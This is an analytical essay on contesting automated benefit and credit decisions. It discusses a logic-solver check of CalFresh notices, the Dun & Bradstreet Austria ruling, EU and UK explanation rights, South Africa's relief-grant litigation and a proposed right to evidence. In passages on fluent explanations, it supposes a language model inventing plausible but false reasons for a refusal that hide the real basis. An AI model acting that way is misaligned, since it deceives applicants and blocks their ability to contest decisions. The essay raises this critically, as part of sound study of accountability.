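Recourse accepts the decision as it stands. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) contrasts recourse with contesting a decision, which starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) adds that recourse aims to change a future decision, while contesting aims to change a past one. Every denial in Arunkumar V's benchmark is correct under the encoded rules, so the benchmark can't test whether an explanation helps anyone notice an unlawful denial.

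As in Ana's case, an applicant can have recourse from a denial that should never have happened. The $100,000 asset limit rises with inflation, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) put it at $105,574 for 2026. Suppose a family has $103,000 and no home, and the agency's software still uses the old limit. An explanation that cites the family's assets has recourse validity, because the software would approve the family if it got rid of $3,000. But the family was eligible all along. (Some agencies don't apply the asset rules yet. According to HUD's *Notice PIH 2026-15* (2026), full enforcement begins for most of them on 1 January 2027.)

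The recourse calculation would not reveal this mistake, because it uses the same wrong limit as the decision. Finding it requires comparing the software's rule with the law, which formal checks on legal grounds are meant to do. Mistakes about the applicant can be just as hard to see. Huang and Grote argue that explanations of what would have changed the outcome are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation. They suggest letting people try a limited number of their own changes. If Ana could remove her lodger from the application and see it approved, she would know that the lodger had made the difference, but not that his wages don't count under the law.

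A family that suspects a mistake needs a hearing rather than advice on reapplying. Public-housing applicants have a right to one, according to the Gillis Long Desk Manual's *Basic Principles*. The agency must give them a written statement of the factual grounds for the denial, with enough detail for them to understand it. Someone other than the original decision-maker must hold the hearing.

A family that appeals a denial needs the full list of reasons as much as one that plans to reapply, because any independent reason that holds is enough to make the denial correct. A family that proves its assets were under the limit will still lose if it owns a suitable home. The list also has to be accurate, or the family may spend the hearing arguing against a ground that played no part in the decision.

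## Checking benefit notices against the law with a logic solver

A family refused benefits can only contest the decision if it knows whether the reasons in the letter are legally valid. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a system that automates part of that check. A language model translates the explanation into formal logic, rather than writing the explanation itself. A logic solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, then compares the translation with the rules of CalFresh.

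The explanations come from notices of action, the letters a California county sends when it refuses, reduces or ends a household's benefits. According to LA County DPSS, the department that handles CalFresh in Los Angeles, an adequate notice gives the reasons for the decision, the specific regulations behind them and any calculations. The notice is often the only account of the decision an applicant sees, because she has no access to the county's software or the caseworker's reasoning.

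Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla therefore test the notice against the law instead of examining the software. Suppliers may refuse to disclose how their products work, and even full disclosure would not establish that a decision was lawful. The notice has to meet the same legal standard whether a person, a decision tree or a predictive model made the decision. But a notice can pass without giving the real reason for the decision. Ben's letter would pass even though it cited his income and the software had based the decision on his postcode.

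Faulty notices are common. A statewide computer system generates the notices, and LA County DPSS warns staff in *Notice of Action* that some contain inaccurate language. In fiscal year 2024, the official error rate for SNAP refusals, terminations and suspensions was 43.81% nationally and 39.84% in California, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). This rate counts a late or unclear notice as an error even if the decision was right, so the true share of wrong denials is probably lower. FRAC (2026), an advocacy group, mistakenly treats the rate as the share of households wrongly turned down, and the 44% that Magesh and colleagues cite for wrong denials appears to be the same error rate.

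### From a regulation to a solver

The system starts from the CalFresh rules in California's policy manual. Software splits them into provisions and builds a fixed vocabulary of legal terms, such as gross income and household size, merging terms that mean nearly the same thing. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, then rewrites each provision as a formal rule in this vocabulary. The system stores each rule with its section number.

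The notice goes through the same process. Software matches its wording to the vocabulary, and o1 turns its reasoning into an if-then rule. Differently worded notices can become the same rule. For example, "jurisdiction mismatch" and "you must live in the county you file in" both become a comparison of two counties. The facts of the case come from the record of an appeal hearing. The system fetches the regulations that the notice relies on and gives them to the solver, along with the rule and the facts.

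A set of statements is satisfiable if there is at least one way for all of them to be true together. If there is none, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a small group of statements that already contradict one another. Take these three:

- The applicant's income is $2,500.
- Anyone with an income above $2,000 is ineligible.
- The applicant is eligible.

Any two of them can be true together, but all three cannot, so they form a core. Adding rules about residency would not remove the conflict. Each regulation is labeled with its section number, so a reviewer can use the core to find the provisions involved.

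A core is close to a certificate in Fok and Weld's sense, since a reviewer can see without trusting the solver that three short statements contradict each other. A satisfiable result is much less informative because it means only that the solver found no conflict among the statements it received.

### A termination in San Diego

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla follow one case through the whole system. San Diego County ended the CalFresh benefits of someone who lived alone because "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one." The hearing record showed earnings of $728.11 and unemployment benefit of $1,950.30, which add up to $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082.

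The regulation translated into a rule that a household is not eligible if its gross income is above the limit for its size. The notice translated into a rule of the same form. Given both rules, the income figures and the termination, the solver returned "satisfiable", so the notice could serve as a legal justification.

The researchers then changed only the outcome, to "eligible." This time the solver returned "unsatisfiable," because an income above the limit cannot justify an approval. The unsatisfiable core contained §63-409.111, the provision the original notice was based on.

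The contradiction doesn't depend on the law, although this looks like a check against it. The notice's own rule makes anyone above the limit ineligible, so it would conflict with an approval even without the regulation.

### Fifty notices and their opposites

The evaluation repeated this procedure on 50 appeal cases, ten for each of five grounds. Each case rested on a single provision. The correct solver result was satisfiable for the original outcome and unsatisfiable for the flipped one.

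| Ground | Original outcome: solver correct | Flipped outcome: solver correct | F1 for finding the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student status | 90% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Residency | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Resources | 100% | 100% | 0.72 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the provisions named by the system that were expected with the share of the expected provisions that it named. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the cores consistently included the expected provision. If so, an F1 of 0.51 corresponds to a list of about three provisions, one of them correct, and 0.83 to a list of one or two. A lawyer could work with a list of three, but an applicant with an income case might spend her time on the wrong provision.

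The paper gives the solver's overall accuracy as 97.7%, but the rows above give 98 correct results out of 100. The 97.7% figure matches a different test of the system, in which the solver agreed with the judge in 42 of 43 appeal cases.

The difference between 97.7% and 98% is trivial, but the two tests are not equally demanding. A flipped notice tells someone, in effect, that she qualifies because her income is too high. Even a person who had never heard of CalFresh would notice that something was wrong. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla claim that their system finds faults in notices that look reasonable to readers, but the flipped notices do not look reasonable, and the researchers showed no notices to readers. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *FNS Notice Improvement Guidance* describes clients as the ultimate judge of whether a notice works and calls for notices that are usable as well as legal.

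The 43-case test seems much better because it included notices that judges had overturned, which contained real errors. But the F1 scores given for it on the five grounds are identical to those in the table, even though the two tests used different kinds of faulty notices, so it is hard to know which test produced the scores.

The facts in these cases also came from the hearing, which may already have exposed the error. In one case, the county ended a Los Angeles woman's benefits in April 2019, saying she had not completed a six-monthly report. She appealed in December, after the usual 90-day deadline, and the county asked the judge to dismiss the appeal. The judge refused because the notice had not given a specific enough reason or cited specific law. In May 2020 the county conceded that she had sent the report on time.

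Before the hearing, the county held that the report was incomplete, and a solver working from that claim would have found the notice consistent. The solver could have found the contradiction only after the hearing, when the county had already found it.

### Errors that do not contradict anything

Wrongful refusals are harder for a solver to catch than wrongful approvals. Suppose the person in San Diego had only the $728.11 in earnings, and the county sent the same notice. The regulation bars people above the limit, but it does not make everyone below the limit eligible, since some other rule may bar them. An income of $728.11 is therefore consistent with being ineligible, so the notice passes the solver's check.

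The San Diego notice fails the solver's check only if the system also enters the notice's claim that income exceeds the limit as a fact, which the $728.11 figure contradicts. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla describe the reasons in a notice as claims to test, but the translation they print for this case contains only the if-then rule. The cases with flipped outcomes don't settle the matter either. People appeal against refusals, terminations and reductions, so flipping the outcome will usually have produced a wrongful approval.

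If the claim is entered as a fact, a county could run the system on every notice before posting it. The system could stop a notice that cites excess income when the file shows income of $728.11, or one that cites missing proof of residency when the proof is in the file. A hurried official might overlook these mistakes.

The system would still find no error in Ana's letter. Her file lists her income as $2,600, so the notice, the facts and the limit are all consistent. The rule that a lodger's wages don't count would expose the error, but the system fetches only the regulations that a notice relies on, and hers relies on the income limit. Even with the lodger rule included, the solver would need data showing that $900 of the total came from a lodger, and a single figure for gross income doesn't include that detail.

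A notice that omits one of several independent grounds would probably pass too, because a single true ground makes a refusal consistent with the law. The evaluation left such cases out.

### Who checks the translation

The solver's logic is reliable, but it applies whatever rules o1 wrote. In a separate test, four language models translated three short CalFresh rules, with 30 attempts at each. A translation counted as successful if the solver could read it and it preserved the rule's meaning. o1 succeeded in 7 of 90 attempts with minimal instructions and in 85 with a strict template.

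Newer models would probably do better, but the larger problem is an error in the answer key. One of its three rules makes a household eligible if it includes someone who is over 60 or disabled. Such a household actually has to meet the net income limit instead of the gross income limit, according to LA County DPSS's *Maximum Gross Income Level*. Under the answer key's rule, a 65-year-old with an income of $10,000 a month would qualify for food assistance. The template led o1 to reproduce the incorrect rule in 29 of 30 attempts, and all 29 counted as successes.

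Under another published rule, anyone who lives in a county and applies there is eligible. Combined with the income rule, this makes a San Diego resident with an income of $2,678.41 a month both eligible and ineligible, so no notice to that person could be consistent with both. The system may never detect the contradiction, because a notice about income doesn't cause it to retrieve the residency rule.

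The citations also have problems. The project's examples cite five different section numbers for the gross income limit. One is §63-301.1, but §63-301 of California DSS's *Food Stamp Regulations* covers how quickly counties must process applications. That citation would not help an applicant contest an income calculation.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. *Law And Order* (2026), on turning tax law into code, warns that a program can run normally and still encode a different rule from the legal text. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model translated four statements into code. The researchers accepted three wrong translations as correct and discovered the mistakes only while preparing the paper. Human translations may not be a safe standard either. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports an audit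 of two datasets that pair English sentences with reference translations into logic. About 42% of the translations checked were wrong.

In one automatic safeguard, called a round trip, a model translates the law into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and software compares the two logical versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applied this to Texas statutes, where the vocabulary of nearly 200 terms made checking by hand impractical at scale. The comparison misses any error that appears in both logical versions. If the first translation drops an exception, the English version will lack it too, and the two logical versions will match.

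The CalFresh system has a similar weakness, because o1 translates both the regulation and the notice. If it mistranslates a phrase the same way both times, the two translations will agree despite the error.

A model can also help decide which translations a person should check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* reports that the model Gemma wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct translations in one dataset, so the translations it flags are worth a lawyer's review. That figure doesn't measure how many wrong translations a model misses.

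One big advantage of formal rules over free-text explanations is that a lawyer can check a rule once and the county can then use it for every notice. She would have to check it again when the law changed. The San Diego limit of $2,082 had risen to $2,510 by October 2024, according to San Diego County's *Income Limits*, so a solver with the old figure would accept a notice that refused someone with an income of $2,300. But each notice needs its own translation, and nobody could review them all.

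Reading a formal rule beside its regulation is also not enough, because an exception may be in another section. A better check might be to run the rules on invented households whose eligibility an experienced caseworker already knows. A 65-year-old with an income of $10,000 a month would have exposed the faulty rule in the answer key, and Ana and her lodger would make another good test.

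## The legal right to an explanation after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Applicants' rights to an explanation depend on where they live, but they generally can't require an agency to run its letters through a logic solver. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes an important decision about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, in a case about a ten-euro-a-month phone contract, the EU's highest court ruled that it does.

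### A good score and a refusal

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerns a customer, CK, whom an Austrian mobile operator turned down because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. A federal court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had complied, although it had disclosed nothing more.

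The score CK received showed that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal was based on her being unable to pay ten euros a month. When CK challenged the city's decision, the administrative court in Vienna saw clear signs that the company had given her false information. It appointed an expert, who said that she needed the personal data used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply other people's scores from the same period.

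The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, in particular, whether the GDPR requires the information to be broad enough for a person to check whether it is accurate, meaning that the decision was really based on it.

### What the Court required

The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

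A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data has to show them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court found that an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR. A company therefore can't end the matter by calling its formula confidential. However, the Vienna court had pointed out that a person who never sees the material can't check it herself.

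The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, but the Court did not add that the person must be able to confirm that the explanation is faithful. Its adviser in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), had proposed that the information should let CK check whether it corresponded to the facts and whether the stated method really led to the result. The Court answered the Vienna court's question about accuracy together with two others, and its answer doesn't mention verification. It did say that people can check their personal data through a separate right to see them, but that right doesn't help someone whose data are correct and whose explanation is false.

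*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets the ruling as entitling people to enough explanation to check and contest the result. The Court said that the main purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions. But an explanation can meet each of the Court's stated requirements and still give the reader no way to check it.

### Whether a fluent explanation would be enough

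CK had grounds to doubt her explanation because it didn't fit the refusal. A language model would probably have produced one that did. For example, it could have listed her age and a recent change of address as counting against her, and she would have had no reason to object. If the model had invented those reasons, the explanation would have been unlawful, but probably nobody would have complained.

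A faithful explanation can also comply with the law without revealing an error. Suppose Ana lived in the EU and software alone had refused her. Her letter might explain that the software added her lodger's wages to her own and would have approved her if the total had been within the limit. She would then know which data the software used, how it used them, and what would have changed the result. But unless she knows the lodger rule, she may still conclude that the refusal was correct.

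The ruling would at least give her more than a letter that mentioned only "household income of $2,600", which doesn't tell her whose wages the software counted. (The lodger's wages are also the lodger's personal data, so a cautious agency might send that line to a regulator instead of to Ana.)

The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, though the Court reads this broadly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, it held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right might therefore also apply when an agency relies heavily on a supplier's risk score.

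### What technical explanations cannot show

The Court suggested giving people what is known as a counterfactual explanation, which tells them how different data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations can't show that a decision was wrong, even when they conflict with common sense.

Suppose a lender refuses a woman who earns €30,000 and explains that it would have approved her at €30,100. She objects that two people so alike should get the same answer. If she is right, the lender's model is wrong about one of them, but perhaps the person earning €30,100 should have been refused too. There may also be no mistake, since a lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical applicant who is 18.

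The same problem affects LIME, a feature attribution method that estimates how each input influences predictions for similar cases. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the woman's chances, something is probably wrong with the model's estimates for people like her, but the decision to refuse her may still have been correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would work better. A person could show that the lender had wrong information about her, and that the correct information would have changed the decision. She could produce evidence that the model did not use, as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay. Or she could learn that equally good models give different results for her.

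Models trained in the same way can disagree because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Say that 70 out of 100 equally good models would refuse the woman and 30 would approve her. If she should be approved, 70 of them are wrong, and if she should be refused, 30 are. A lender that happened to end up with one of these models therefore had at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong:

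chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that refuse, share that approve)

This is a good reason to look at her case again, but it doesn't prove that she should have been approved. Agreement among the models wouldn't prove that the refusal was right either, because models trained on the same bad data can all make the same mistake.

The argument is stronger for credit than for benefits. Someone refused a loan can check the explanation only against rules of thumb, such as that similar people should be treated alike. Benefits decisions often have to follow a definite rule. A letter stating that the software counted the lodger's wages, together with the rule that they don't count, proves that Ana was wrongly refused.

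Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, concludes that explanations should include the legal justification for a decision as well as a technical account. He calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can formally comply with the law while telling the customer nothing she can use. In one of his examples, an applicant is told that her age of 55 contributed 40% towards her rejection, but not whether the lender was legally allowed to count it against her.

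Górski is right to ask for both a justification and an account of what the software did. A justification would give Ana a rule to look up, and a logic solver could check part of the justification. But a language model can find plausible legal grounds for almost any refusal, so a justification alone could hide the real reason, as it did for Ben.

### Decisions that an official signs

Many public decisions fall outside the GDPR right because an official makes them with a machine's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these. It applies when someone uses the output of a listed high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that public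 authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems. The article also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski therefore thinks it doesn't cover credit scoring, where consumers have a right to an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), that right took effect on 20 November 2026 and requires only that the assessment involve automated processing. Article 86 might not help Ana, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

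The United Kingdom's rules have a different scope. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has provided safeguards for people subject to significant, solely automated decisions. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) lists these as rights to information about the decision, to make representations, to human intervention and to contest the outcome. They don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the result.

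This assumes that meaningful human involvement provides some protection. But the trained caseworkers in Los Angeles chose their own answers and still missed most of the chatbot's mistakes. An applicant could lose the Article 22C safeguards because an official was involved, even if that official made an honest effort but missed the error.

In December 2026 Huq argued that an older duty should fill this gap. A public authority must ask itself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer it. The House of Lords applied this duty to the education secretary, who in 1976 had ordered Tameside's newly elected council to go ahead with replacing the grammar schools it wanted to keep. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords found that he had not established whether the council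 could manage without those teachers.

Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as looking into the case. The more the official relies on the recommendation, the more they need to know about the system. A British official using a tool like Michigan's would presumably have to ask how often its flags are wrong.

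Courts enforce this duty lightly. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. It isn't enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested closer review where AI threatens important interests, but Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because a rational decision may come to require information about a system.

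The duty could keep agencies from adopting bad systems, which might prevent more errors than any letter would. It is less useful in a single case, because an official with good reason to trust a system can still approve one of its mistakes. Huq's argument would help Ana most if the inquiry included testing the software on households with lodgers.

### The South African relief grant

South Africa's courts are considering what happens when the rules for checking applications are flawed. The country's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no other income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations issued in 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the results of automated checks as final. The checks searched applicants' bank accounts and government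 databases for income, and could count any deposit, including a loan or money received for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by 2022, though this alone doesn't show how many people wrongly lost the grant.

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* that Judge Leonard Twala found the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people.

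The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury warned of costs of up to R139 billion a year if the grant expanded as the High Court had ordered. The judges questioned whether an online system unfairly excluded people without phones or digital skills. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants told the court that the database checks had an error rate of 33% and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals. These figures come from one side in the lawsuit, but both would have to be badly wrong for the appeals to be working. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government was waiting for the judgment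 before settling its policy on basic income support.

Better letters would have done little for these applicants. A letter naming the deposit behind a refusal might help an applicant explain that it was a loan from her sister. But she would still lose if the rules counted loans as income or if almost every appeal failed. The lawsuit challenged the rules and the checks for everyone at once, which an explanation of a single refusal could not do.

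### A right to evidence

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes that people should get evidence as well as reasons. They should be able to verify the data used, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test the system. Under the proposal, anyone who received an adverse decision could ask within 30 days to run altered versions of their case, normally up to 50, through the version of the software that decided it. They would see the resulting scores but not the code.

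In Stewart's example, an automated hiring screen rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference. With an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the employer chooses which change to mention and would be unlikely to choose this one.

By the reasoning of Freiesleben and colleagues, Maria's test doesn't prove that she should have passed the screen, because the version of her with the later year might have scored too high. But she may not need to prove that she should have passed. If the law forbids the employer to count her age against her, evidence that it did so matters in itself. Stewart treats such a result as grounds for an appeal, not for automatically reversing the decision.

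To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. The table shows how they ended.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 93% of those with access succeeded, compared with 9% of those without. Six of the failures with access were claims against online platforms, which have legal immunity in the United States for much of what their users post. Stewart warns that the difference in success rates almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and how they get there, so it doesn't establish that evidence wins cases.

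Suppose 1,000 people are refused a benefit and receive their complete files, 100 of which contain an error. Those 100 people appeal and 93 win. The other 900 see that they have no case and give up. A researcher who counted only the appeals would find a 93% success rate among people with evidence, although only 93 of the 1,000 refusals were reversed. Counting appeals can also make evidence look less useful than it is, because people without evidence often can't find a lawyer, so their defeats never enter the records.

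The way Stewart chose and classified the cases adds to the problem. The search for regulators' cases included consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings. Stewart counted a settlement of that size or a formal finding against the defendant as a success, so many of these cases were included because they had succeeded. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to be able to do.

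One person did all the coding, and the results are not entirely consistent. The table above has 11 resolved cases without access, and another table in the same paper has 13. Stewart's discussion describes a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates as a failure despite access, but the list of cases records it as a case without access.

Stewart also compared cases by how well the organisation had explained its decision. Among cases with access to evidence, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the explanation was detailed, partial or missing. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access failed. This fits the claim that explanations alone don't win disputes, but four cases are too few to establish it. If such cases had a 50% chance of success, all four would fail about 6% of the time.

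The better argument for evidentiary rights, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that CK needed the real assessment to show what was wrong with the explanation she was given, however good her case was. Stewart similarly argues that a case should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the person couldn't get the evidence.

### What evidence would cost

Stewart estimates that testing would add less than 10% to the cost of deploying a system. The estimate draws on credit-report disputes in the United States, which cost $5 to $10 each to handle, and on GDPR requests, which cost €15 to €50. Those sums are small compared with a mortgage, but handling one request at the GDPR price could cost about as much as a month of the South African grant. The number of requests is also hard to predict. About 4% of American credit users dispute their reports each year, but people who have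 just lost the money they need for food may be more likely to complain.

People might also use the tests to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 tests reveal very little about a complicated model, and that housing organisations in the United States have sent paired applicants to test landlords since 1968 without the predicted abuse. Simple systems are easier to map. Twelve tests that each halve the remaining range can find an income limit between $0 and $4,096 to the nearest dollar. This hardly matters for benefits, where the limit is already public, but it would matter for fraud-detection software, which Stewart would let only licensed representatives or regulators test. Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so regulators would need to make unannounced checks.

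Comparing similar cases raises the confidentiality problem that came up in Vienna. Richard de la Tour suggested that anonymised examples might help CK understand her result. But in a small town, an example with an unusual income and family could identify a neighbour. A court or regulator could compare the full records instead, but the applicant would then have to trust its conclusion.

Using evidence also takes work from the person who receives it. Most participants in the experiment with the fictional model Theta never opened a link, and running tests takes more effort than clicking. Stewart proposes standard tests that run on request, a plain-language report and publicly funded help, but accepts that many people would still need a professional.

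A short, readable reason takes almost no effort to read, and it makes people feel more fairly treated. It can also make the evidence easier to use. Someone who has 50 tests and no idea what went wrong might use them all on her own wages. If her letter mentions the $900 earned by her lodger, she knows to test that first.
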